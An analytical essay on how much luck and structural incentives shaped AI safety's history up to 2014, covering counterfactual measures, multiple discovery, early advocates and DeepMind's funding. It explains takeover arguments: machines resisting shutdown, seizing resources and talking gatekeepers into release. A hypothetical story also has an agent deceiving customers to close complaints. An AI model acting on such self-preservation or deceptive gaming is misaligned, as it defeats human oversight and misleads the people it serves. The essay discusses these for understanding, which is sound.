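# Luck and incentives in the history of AI safety

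## What counts as luck and what counts as structure

AI safety is research and policy meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, including by escaping human control. Around the year 2000, only a few writers were concerned with it. By 2026 it had become a research field, a set of policies at the companies that train the most capable models, and a subject on which heads of government take positions. There are two easy ways to explain this history. One attributes it to accidents, such as a quarrel, a resignation or a close election. The other treats the people as interchangeable, on the grounds that powerful AI was coming anyway, whoever built it would have seen its dangers, and competition between firms and states would have shaped the response in much the same way. The question is how much of the history each account explains.

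The founding of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, shows why the question needs splitting up. By Elon Musk's account, he helped found it in 2015 after a quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, over the dangers of AI. Without the quarrel, somebody might still have started a laboratory to rival Google's, but perhaps two years later, with other people in charge, or as an ordinary company instead of a charity. People who disagree about whether the quarrel was decisive may only be answering different questions, such as whether a rival laboratory would have existed at all or when it would have started, who would have run it and what legal form it would have taken.

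### The terms

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depended on an event that could easily have gone otherwise. A structural incentive is a lasting pressure, such as competition, cost or electoral interest, that pushes whoever holds a position towards the same choice. Replacing a chief executive, for example, doesn't remove it. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if one earlier event had been different. Replaceability is how likely it is that someone else would have done the same thing, and how soon. An outcome is overdetermined when it had several causes, each enough to produce it on its own.

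Gilman's *Thinking Historically about the Future* sorts historical causes into structure, agency and contingency. For the French Revolution, these would be the French state's weak finances, Necker's decision to call the Estates General, and the terrible harvest of 1788. Agency falls between the other two. A decision is contingent to the extent that the same person could easily have decided otherwise, or a different person could easily have held the post, and structural to the extent that anyone in the post would have done the same.

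For any turning point, we can ask whether it would have happened at all, when, who would have brought it about, and what form it would have taken. The answers often differ a great deal for the same event.

### A measure

It is easy to call something a turning point without making a clear claim. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* complains that when researchers call an event critical for an outcome, readers can hardly tell what they mean. Attaching a number makes the claim explicit, even when the number is a rough judgement.

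Let O be an outcome and E an event that may have helped to bring it about. The effect of E on O is P(O|E) − P(O|not E), the chance of the outcome with the event minus its chance without it. This alone does not separate luck from structure, because it leaves out how likely the event was in the first place. So let p be the prior chance of E, as a well-informed observer would have put it shortly beforehand. The share of O's variance due to E is

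p(1 − p) × [P(O|E) − P(O|not E)]² ÷ [P(O)(1 − P(O))]

The denominator is the total uncertainty about O, measured as the variance of a variable that is 1 if O happens and 0 if it does not. This variance is P(O)(1 − P(O)), which is largest at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain. The numerator is how much that variance falls, on average, once the observer learns whether E happened.

In an invented example, a politician who cares about AI safety has an even chance of becoming technology minister, so p = 0.5. A safety bill passes with probability 0.9 if she gets the post and 0.3 if she does not, so the effect of her appointment is 0.6. The bill's overall chance is 0.6 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The appointment contributes 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09 of that variance, a share of 37.5%. If a colleague would probably take up the bill in her absence, raising the 0.3 to 0.8, the effect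 drops to 0.1, the overall chance rises to 0.85, and the appointment's share falls to 0.0025 ÷ 0.1275, or about 2%. The minister works just as hard in both cases, and the newspapers give her the same credit. Only the bill's chance of passing without her has changed, and this is usually the number that people know least about.

The share also depends on the prior chance, p. With 0.9 and 0.3 as before but p at 0.99, the share falls below 4%, although the effect is still 0.6. Structural incentives fit this pattern. Pressure from competitors, for example, may matter enormously to what a company does and still bring very little luck into the history, because it was always likely to be there.

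The measure needs an outcome with a yes-or-no answer, so "when" becomes "by a certain date" and "form" becomes "with a certain feature". Here is the same invented appointment, with p = 0.5 and the helpful colleague in place:

| Outcome | Chance if she is appointed | Chance if she is not | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether: a law passes within ten years | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2% |
| When: it passes within two years | 0.8 | 0.4 | 17% |
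| Who: she is the one who carries it | 0.7 | 0 | 54% |
| Form: it binds companies and is not voluntary | 0.6 | 0.3 | 9% |

A biographer and an economist could both be right about this minister.

When an outcome is overdetermined, the shares of variance credited to single events add up to less than the whole. Suppose two independent events each have an even chance of happening, and either one is enough to produce O. O then has a probability of 0.75, and each event on its own accounts for a third of the variance. The remaining third comes from the interaction between the two events.

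### Path dependence and critical junctures

Some early events matter far more than their size suggests because later ones build on them. In a path-dependent process, early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely. The simplest model of this is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. A ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour, and this is repeated. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is two thirds. The chance of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or a quarter, compared with an eighth for three heads in a row from a fair coin. As the draws continue, the share of red balls settles down, but it can settle anywhere between none and all, and every value is equally likely.

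At each stage, the expected final share of red equals its current share. The expected final share is therefore two thirds if the first draw is red and one third if it is black, a gap of 33 percentage points. By the hundredth draw, the urn holds 101 balls, and drawing red rather than black changes the expected final share by about one point.

If we run thousands of urns for a very long time and sort them by the colour of their hundredth draw, red will hold the majority in three quarters of the urns where that draw was red. Sorting by the first draw gives the same figure. But the hundredth draw had almost no effect on which colour held the majority; it tended to be red because the urn was already mostly red. P(O|not E) therefore has to mean the chance of O if E had gone the other way and everything before it had stayed the same. It would be misleading to use how often O occurs in cases that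 happen to lack E.

The economist W. Brian Arthur calls a common mechanism behind such processes "increasing returns", meaning that the more people choose an option, the more the next person benefits from choosing it. In his example, cars arrive on an island at about the same time. Drivers start out on either side of the road more or less at random, one side gets ahead by chance, and eventually everybody drives on it. The effect is stronger than in the urn, which usually ends up mixed.

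Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, quote the example and then point out that it is historically inaccurate. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Low Countries, Switzerland, Germany, Poland, and much of Spain and Italy, so drivers had little say. They argue that an accumulation of small accidents seldom decides political outcomes, and that scholars do better to study what a few powerful people decided while the usual constraints were loose. That approach suits AI safety, where for long stretches a handful of people controlled most of the money and jobs.

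A critical juncture is a short period in which choices are unusually open and have lasting effects. Capoccia and Kelemen define it in terms of probability, as a relatively short time when the choices of those involved are much more likely to affect the outcome than before or afterwards. For them, a juncture has to be critical for something in particular, since a crisis that transforms a country's party system may leave its courts as they were. It also has to be short compared with the period it shapes. It need not end in change. An episode in which an institution could plausibly have changed course but did not is a near miss, and a history that leaves out near misses will misjudge what caused the changes. They also distinguish junctures from tipping points, where causes build up slowly until they cross a threshold and the outcome has been getting steadily more likely for years.

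Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, also distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen constraints, from productive conditions, which then push events in one direction or another. A public scare about AI might be a permissive condition. Whichever bill happens to be ready at the time would be a productive one, and either condition alone may have no effect.

Capoccia and Kelemen propose a score for the "criticalness" of a juncture. It combines how much the juncture raised the probability of the outcome, how close to certain the outcome then was, and how long the effects lasted relative to the juncture. In their illustration, a decision made years before the outcome that raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.6 can count for more than one made a few hours before that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The jump in probability scores about 0.33 in the first case and 0.05 in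 the second, before any allowance for time. They offer the score as an aid to thought and do not suggest that historians calculate it. Sorting luck from structure also requires the prior chance that the decision would go the way it did, which the score leaves out, because a juncture can have momentous effects even when its result was nearly certain beforehand.

### The case that it would all have happened anyway

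The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, take the opposite view. In *The future of AI is already written*, published in October 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that, to a first approximation, physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. They allow that governments can restrain a technology with good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but say that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as nuclear weapons did.

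The essay gives two kinds of evidence. The first is that inventors often arrive at the same thing at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office with nearly identical telephone designs on the same day, 14 February 1876. The second is that societies with no contact develop similar technologies and institutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. For AI, the essay estimates from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's level first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

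The first kind of evidence draws on the sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote. Merton reversed the usual view of genius by arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples. Those made only once are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", he wrote in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces. Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and other people rediscovered them independently. As Brooke retells the argument, Merton also took scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence, since people who race to publish evidently believe that somebody else is close behind. A discovery may therefore have only one author because that person published before others could finish the same work.

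Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. His admirers tend to leave out these conditions, but a subject that only a few people think about may meet the first and fail the second.

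Merton's evidence for multiples was 264 cases. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched over 40 million journal articles for more. They took 12,564 heavily cited papers that had largely displaced their own most-cited reference, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one breakthrough. They found many such sets and concluded that Merton was right in substance. However, his Poisson model, which treated each multiple as an independent rare event, did not fit the data, which had a long tail in which a few problems attract a great many finders. They also say that funding, infrastructure and collaboration still shape how and when breakthroughs come.

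There are two reasons to doubt their method. Two papers can displace the same predecessor without being independent, since the second team may well have read the first paper. The index behind the count is also fragile. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that one missing citation can move the index from one end of its scale to the other, and that the index can miss a pair of simultaneous discoveries entirely when one cites the other. Missing such pairs would make multiples look rarer than they are, so this flaw does not obviously count against Merton.

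A more serious objection is that lists of multiples leave out the discoveries that only one person or team made, so they can't show how common multiples are. Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove only that independent discovery is possible, and he collects studies that also cover ordinary cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a project's whole life. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in one database, two or more teams had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. Clancy uses figures like these to estimate how replaceable a typical researcher is. If someone drops an idea and the chance that another person publishes it is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54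 and 67%. He warns that the yearly chance may not be constant. It is also much higher for ideas that everyone can see will be important.

That last qualification matters a great deal. At 3% a year, the chance that a substitute turns up within five years is 14%. At an invented 30%, for a goal that many people are pursuing, it is 83%. A larger language model in 2022 was presumably near the higher figure, while an obscure worry about machines that did not yet exist may have been nearer the lower one.

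Evidence from countries cut off from each other supports the same conclusion. Clancy cites work finding that during the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and scientists on the two sides wrote about increasingly different subjects each year. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him and everyone he had asked in America for twenty years.

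### What the critics answer

One reply to Mechanize is that influence is very unevenly spread, so progress can be smooth on average even if a few moments decide nearly everything. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The example is strong, but like the telephone, it is a famous anecdote, which shows that such moments exist but not how common they are. Even without Petrov, one of his superiors might have doubted the warning.

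Another reply is that similar technology can exist under very different institutions. France kept nuclear reactors at the centre of its electricity supply, while Germany, a comparably wealthy country, shut its last ones in 2023. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Jedlička distinguishes strong technological determinism, in which technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, from a weak form in which society also influences technology, but technology has the greater influence. Barnett and colleagues write in the strong form, though their concession about delay brings them closer to the weak one.

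Drago's *Technocalvinism* attacks the claim about technology itself. The peoples of Mesoamerica knew the wheel and put it on children's toys, but never ran carts along the long paved causeways they built. Governments deliberately subsidised renewable energy until it could compete. The maker of a "historical tech tree" of more than 1,550 inventions, writing in Asterisk, gives another difficult case. Technologies do depend on earlier ones in a branching order, but the hourglass first appears in the fourteenth century, some thirteen hundred years after the blown glass it needs. Drago's sharpest point is that no observation could count against determinism if its defenders can answer every case of a technology that people could have built and did not by replying that it was never decisively important or is still on its way.

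Drago also overstates his case. He credits a few choices, including Google's publication of its transformer research and the release of ChatGPT, with bringing general AI decades closer. He cites the shortening of expert forecasts since 2020, but forecasts also shorten when people discover that a problem was easier than they had thought, so we can't tell from the change alone how much time those choices saved.

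The two sides disagree less than they seem to once we separate whether a technology appears, when it appears, who invents it and what form it takes. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a valuable technology will appear, and it limits the delay to a few years for inventions that many people are already pursuing. It also shows that luck can affect who gets the credit. The patent office recorded Bell's filing as the fifth that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and that order helped Bell become known as the telephone's inventor. Simultaneous invention is weak evidence about form, even in science, since Li and colleagues readily imagine a world that got its theory of computation from Alonzo Church instead of Alan Turing. The comparison of Aztecs and Spaniards covers some ten thousand years, so a century's delay would hardly show in it, while the whole history of AI safety covers about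 twenty-five. The critics' cases are mostly about timing and form. Only Petrov's is about whether something happens at all, and it concerns a catastrophe that did not happen.

The determinist case has a wider gap. Nearly all its evidence is about technologies, along with a few very broad features of states. A voluntary testing policy, a charity's grant programme or a clause in a statute is a different sort of thing. Competition may well push firms towards similar policies, but the argument for that has to rest on those firms' incentives, not on examples such as aluminium smelting.

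### How to test a counterfactual

Capoccia and Kelemen endorse a "minimal-rewrite rule", under which a counterfactual should change as little of the real past as possible. The best candidates are available options that the people involved seriously considered and narrowly rejected. A history in which a board votes the other way is worth discussing, but one in which nobody invents the transistor changes too much to be useful. The rule also limits how far forward a counterfactual can run, because the assumption that all else stayed equal gets weaker with every year.

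The rewritten history then has to include the substitutes, meaning others who had the money, motive and skill, and note whether any of them had already begun. A rival with a half-finished draft or a team already hired is far better evidence than a general feeling that someone would have stepped in. Most of the effort should go into this step, because accounting for substitutes alone reduced the share in the minister's case from 37.5% to 2%.

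The best source for the prior chance p is odds that somebody wrote down in advance, such as election betting markets, forecasts, or a memo in which an official guesses how a vote will go. The final margin is a poorer guide than it seems, because a bill can pass by one vote either when the outcome was in real doubt or when party managers had enough votes and let nervous members vote against it. People bet on who will win an election, but much less often on what will follow if that candidate wins, so P(O|E) and P(O|not E) usually remain matters of judgement, and an honest estimate of them is a range.

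Comparing countries or firms can substitute for the missing experiment because, as Capoccia and Kelemen point out, something that didn't happen in one place may have happened in another. Capoccia's work on Europe between the wars compares democracies that collapsed with others that survived similar crises, which told him more than the collapses alone could have. But earlier cases influence later ones. AI companies hire each other's staff and read each other's policies, and ministries copy each other's institutes, so five organisations may be doing the same thing only because one did it by chance and the others copied it.

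Hindsight makes all these tests harder to apply. Gilman argues that because historians know how things turned out, outcomes feel overdetermined to them in a way they didn't to the people living through the events. Knowing the outcome also determines which facts historians look up. He complains that social theorists treat contingency as the noise left over once they have extracted the signal. His counterexample is the pandemic of 2020, when a new virus, an American election year and a vaccine technology that had just matured all coincided, with no common cause behind the timing. Outside universities the opposite bias is common, partly because a dramatic dismissal is easier to remember than ten years of falling computing costs. Gilman calls the great-man theory the most common folk history, because people experience their own choices vividly and hardly notice the structures around them.

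Participants' accounts are indispensable, since they are often the only record of a private dinner or a closed meeting, but participants have a stake in how the story is told. Founders benefit from having been essential, while people under criticism benefit from having had no choice, so "it would have happened anyway" serves as an excuse as well as a theory. Barnett and colleagues end their essay on inevitability with an invitation to apply for a job, and Drago, himself a start-up founder, remarks that people who truly believed an outcome was certain would not need to recruit for it. Letters, minutes and messages from before the outcome are more reliable than interviews from after it. The most reliable testimony goes against the witness's own interest, as when a person who took the credit in public admits that somebody else was a month behind.

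## A handful of founders, 2000 to 2014

On 27 July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. "Singularity" meant a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast to understand. The Institute later became a centre of concern about advanced AI, but its founders originally wanted to build it. The online chronology *Timeline of AI safety* quotes the purpose they gave on their tax filings: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

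### From building AI to making it safe

Early on, Yudkowsky expected that the first AI that could rewrite itself would improve so fast that it would soon have almost absolute physical power over the world. He thought this was unavoidable, and that what mattered was how the AI would choose to use that power. He sketched a "Friendly AI" whose main goal was to become friendlier, and which would keep revising its idea of friendliness as it learned from experience. He later proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agree. He didn't specify how much agreement this would require.

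The Institute changed the wording on its tax filings in 2007, but Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, say it is unclear when it stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and began working on its dangers instead. Yudkowsky has called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

This turn had no obvious structural incentive behind it. Nobody was buying safe superintelligence in 2002, and no regulator was asking for it. The Institute was also small enough that Yudkowsky could redirect it by changing his mind. But anyone who held his premises and kept thinking about them would probably have started to worry. It may have been less likely that someone with those premises would have an institute at all.

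Yudkowsky also turned out to be good at recruiting. In the "AI box" experiments he played an AI locked inside a computer and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The gatekeepers in the first three experiments, two in 2002 and one in 2005, all let him out. The results are weak evidence about real machines, but they were a memorable argument against the idea that people could simply keep a dangerous AI confined. When the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, Yudkowsky wrote for it at length. LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place, grew out of his posts. The early money came largely from two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

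### Bostrom and *Superintelligence*

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the thought experiment that people still associate with AI safety, in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory. Two years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the study of threats from advanced AI a place in academia, along with other large questions about humanity's future.

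The example rests on two general claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a machine will not become kind merely by becoming clever. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that very different goals give a machine some of the same reasons for action. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a goal-seeking system would try to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal, since each of these helps with almost any goal. A paperclip machine would therefore fight people who wanted to switch it off, without any malice towards them.

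The obvious repairs don't work well. If the machine is told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down, it can never be quite certain that it counted correctly. Counting again can always make it slightly more certain, so it has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. Nate Soares and colleagues showed that a shutdown button raises a similar difficulty. If the machine values being switched off less than carrying on, it will resist. If it values being switched off more, it will try to get its overseers to press the button. If the designers balance the two exactly, it will take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

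These arguments assume that an advanced AI would act like an agent maximising some measure of value. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, don't obviously behave that way, so it is unclear whether an intelligent machine would have to.

Bostrom gathered the arguments into *Superintelligence* (2014). Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and research and funding grew quickly afterwards. Burden and colleagues are right to say only that the publicity "may have contributed", because neural networks had begun to win at image recognition in 2012 and then at video games, which made powerful AI seem much closer. In Soifer's terms, that progress was a permissive condition and the book was a productive one. In 2004, the book would probably have found few readers in Silver Lake or Silicon Valley who could act on it. Without the book, a public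 newly curious about AI in 2014 could have picked up a different worry, such as unemployment.

### Who else had the idea

Others had described the danger before Yudkowsky did. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage, and he mentioned Samuel Butler, who had raised the possibility in 1863. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, so it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

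| Who | The danger as they put it | Independent? | What it led to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alan Turing, 1950–51 | Machines may outthink people and take control | Partly, since he referred to Butler | No organisation |
| Norbert Wiener, 1960 | A machine may pursue the aims we gave it in ways we can't foresee or reverse | Probably; he came to it from his own work on automatic control | No organisation |
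| I. J. Good, 1965 | Machines that design better machines will leave human intelligence far behind | Doubtful, since he knew Turing well | No organisation |
| Edward Fredkin, 1979 | It will be hard to match the goals of very clever machines to human ones | Unclear | No organisation |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Runaway progress could end in human extinction | No, he drew heavily on Good | No organisation, but a popular term |
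| Richard Posner, 2004 | Self-aware machines may refuse to take orders from a duller species | Apparently yes | No organisation |
| Steve Omohundro, 2008 | Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself | Doubtful, eight years after the Institute began | Bostrom developed the argument |
| Stuart Russell, 2016 | People may lose control of a system that optimises the wrong objective | No, he credited Wiener | A research centre at Berkeley |

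The table is weaker evidence of multiple discovery than its length suggests, because Butler, Turing, Good and Vinge form something close to a chain of influence. Wiener and Posner are the best cases of independent discovery. Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, devoted part of a book on catastrophes to the subject, and the Institute's staff later judged that he had apparently reached the idea without reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Two or three separate discoveries are still enough to show that the idea did not depend on one person, and that somebody could have written it down in 2010 even if Yudkowsky had never lived.

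Merton's condition about the number of investigators did not hold for the organisation, because almost nobody was working on the problem. Most of the precursors were established figures with other things to do, and they could lose some respect by taking up the subject. The astronomer Martin Rees, who was himself worried about human extinction, wrote in 2003 that Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it. An outsider with no academic career had less to lose. This helps explain what kind of person would found such an institute, but not why such a person was around and wanted to.

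The *Timeline of AI safety* lists no organisation devoted to the problem in the forty years between Wiener's article and the Institute. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for events that have not happened yet, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a rough estimate of (0 + 1) ÷ (40 + 2), or about 2.4% a year. That happens to be close to Clancy's figure for how often another academic picks up a dropped idea. At 2.4% a year, the chance that somebody else would have founded such an organisation in the fourteen years to 2014 is a little under 30%.

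That is surely too low for the 2000s. Computers were far better than in 1960, Bill Joy had warned a wide public about future technologies in Wired in April 2000, and Bostrom was already at work. His Oxford institute was a partly developed alternative that might have filled Yudkowsky's place, though it was not wholly separate, since the two men's ideas developed together. Suppose Yudkowsky had an even chance of becoming an organiser, and that a lasting organisation by 2014 was 95% likely if he did. If it was 30% likely without him, he accounts for about 45% of the variance in whether one existed. If Bostrom's presence raises that 30% to 80%, Yudkowsky's share falls to 5%. The 5% figure looks closer for whether any organisation existed at all.

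The field would have been different, though. Bostrom's institute consisted of academics writing for other academics, and it had no obvious reason to produce many online recruits or an annual conference where programmers met investors. Another possible substitute was machine ethics, which was named in 1987 and had its own symposium in 2005. Its best-known book, *Moral Machines* (2008) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, is about teaching robots right from wrong. Without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, donors who worried about AI might well have funded that work instead, and the problem of machines that resist correction might not have received attention for years.

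### How DeepMind found its first investor

The same small circle helped launch DeepMind, the company that made general AI a commercial project. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the sorts of thinking people can. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg was the link to Yudkowsky's circle and had won a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize for his research. In 2011 Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

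Legg's wish to build AGI had other sources, and he would have written his thesis even without the Institute. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg connects his thinking to the mathematical theory of his collaborator Marcus Hutter, in which a good enough predictor becomes a general agent once it can also search and respond to rewards.

Hassabis had difficulty raising money for DeepMind. He told a Stanford audience that his plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else, and that investors "were quite confused" (McDowell, 2026). *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (Tremendous, 2026), an angel investor's blog post, defends the investors who said no, since the company had no product to show them.

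Hassabis told the New York Times, in an account that Business Insider repeats, that he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked to him about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, two pieces of equal value. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, the page for an interview with him, also mentions that chess helped him raise the money. It lists a talk he gave that year at the Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky's annual conference, which Thiel funded, according to the database LittleSis.

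Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), adds more people to the story. As Millicosm's *Book Review* retells it, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both of them to Thiel. In a podcast interview summarised in Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Mallaby also credits Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm, with championing the deal when most people thought AI was a dead end. These accounts are compatible, but each credits a different person with the decisive part. Hassabis's version is first-hand and naturally features his own preparation.

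Yudkowsky's introduction was probably the easiest part to replace. A man who had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, and who was speaking at a conference Thiel paid for, would very likely have found another way to reach him. The conference and an investor who liked unfashionable bets were harder to replace. Tallinn says he invested only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, so he was no substitute for Thiel in the first round.

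A second *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, posted on LessWrong, reports that Thiel declined to invest further in late 2012 partly because the field had become too mainstream for him. If so, without Thiel, DeepMind would perhaps have had to wait two or three years for less adventurous investors. But by then, as Millicosm notes, success in image recognition had set off a race to hire AI researchers, and Hassabis and Legg might have ended up as employees of a large company. A laboratory aiming at AGI would probably have appeared somewhere before long, but it is much less clear that it would have been independent, based in London, and founded in part by someone who ranked AI as the century's greatest danger.

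### A history without the advocates

One counterfactual history, presented as a story, removes the early advocates. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Sam Altman, who in reality later led OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, never become worried about AI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction.

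In this quiet timeline, neural networks still succeed at image recognition, but companies buy the computing power years later than they did in reality. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research. The first large language models arrive in 2021 as a dull cloud service. They have had hardly any training on human preferences, so customers have to deal with offensive output themselves. By 2025 automated agents are causing small scandals. One telecoms system learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already called. Companies respond with monitoring dashboards, and nobody proposes a pause. Then the industry discovers that larger models work much better. Chips have improved by then, so it can catch up very fast, and companies are running models well beyond GPT-4 internally by 2027. By 2028 people are handing over control of infrastructure to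 systems they barely understand, and it is probably too late by the time they treat safety as urgent.

A commenter on the story made a different guess. In a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, progress by 2025 would be perhaps six months to a year behind. Different people would run different companies, and there would be less talk of doom and less work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. Otherwise that world would look much like ours. Philosophy students already learned about thinking machines, the chess computer Deep Blue was famous, and Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were publishing dates for human-level AI. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions sped up meetings that would have happened anyway, though between different combinations of people.

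The writer replied that people who argue this way treat technology as predetermined. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, with the goals they had at the time, would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. Solar power languished for a couple of decades even though the technology was available. He also argued that founders have a lasting influence, and that firms whose founders cared about safety from the start still differ greatly from the rest. Engineers who thought of their models as clever parrots would respond to each failure by trying to reduce the error rate, and would lack the concepts to see it as a sign of something worse.

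Their disagreement about speed depends on how many people would have tried making language models much larger without believing in AGI. In the story, language models make money almost from the beginning, unlike solar power in the 1970s, and profitable products attract competitors who try bigger versions. It is hard to see why several rich companies in the story would go years without trying larger models. A delay of more than a year is still plausible, because the early believers were willing to spend before there were any profits.

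The sudden catch-up also depends on chips continuing to improve even though few people are buying them for AI. The writer explains this with demand from cryptocurrency and an antitrust settlement that spreads advanced chip-making equipment to several manufacturers. Each is possible, but together with the missing founders and the unworried professors, they break the minimal-rewrite rule several times. Without the settlement, the ending may well arrive later and more slowly.

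The two agree more about safety than they seem to, since both expect less of it. They disagree about whether engineers would have invented the missing part once their systems began to misbehave. In 2011 Legg guessed that the main obstacle was cultural, and that it would ease as AI progressed and people began to expect human-level machines in their lifetimes. His guess supports the commenter's view that the concern would have spread. It is less reassuring about timing, because a field that starts when the systems are already in use has no earlier decade of theory and no trained people to draw on.

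### Did the advocates start the race they feared?

In early 2023 Altman wrote, in a post reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot, that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion. Critics of the safety movement make a similar claim as a criticism, arguing that its advocates told ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and would decide the future, and so persuaded some of them to try to build it first. This criticism applies more strongly to the Institute's early years, when its stated purpose was to build a superintelligence itself.

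Altman had an obvious reason to say this, since Yudkowsky had been accusing companies like his of endangering the world, and he could reply that Yudkowsky had started it. Still, his claim about DeepMind agrees with Mallaby's account, and as one of the people who became interested, he can at least report his own experience. "More than anyone else" is very hard to believe when the comparison includes the researchers who made neural networks work and the companies that made the chips.

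One defence of the advocates is that they did little to speed up AI, because Hassabis would have reached Thiel anyway or someone else would have funded him a little later. Another is that they put a better kind of company in the lead. On this view, AGI would otherwise have come from a bank or a technology giant with no interest in the danger, so their influence was worthwhile even if it sped up the race. A third, drawn from the quiet timeline, is that an early start gave people years of warning while the systems were still weak.

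The first two defences can both be true only if the advocates had little effect on when AGI companies appeared and a large effect on what those companies were like. DeepMind gives this some support. Legg's ambition came from academic theory, and he had the same fears as Yudkowsky's circle. The second review of Mallaby's book describes Hassabis as never having belonged to the Singularity crowd, yet he shared that crowd's assumption that a single careful project had the best chance of producing safe AI. He imagined gathering the best scientists at a secluded site to work on it together.

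The charge is also hardest to answer when it concerns that hope. A plan for one careful project protects people only if nobody starts a second one, and the advocates had spent ten years explaining to rich and competitive men why the first to succeed might control the future. Legg saw part of the problem in 2011, when he warned that companies or governments might "secretly panic" and begin an arms race once mainstream researchers began to worry. He expected the panic to come from outsiders who had discovered the danger late. But Musk, who helped start the rival laboratory in 2015, was already a DeepMind investor.

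## Why OpenAI was founded and why it turned commercial, 2014 to 2019

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for several hundred million dollars. The purchase paid the early investors, including Musk, and put the best-known attempt to build AGI inside one of the world's richest companies.

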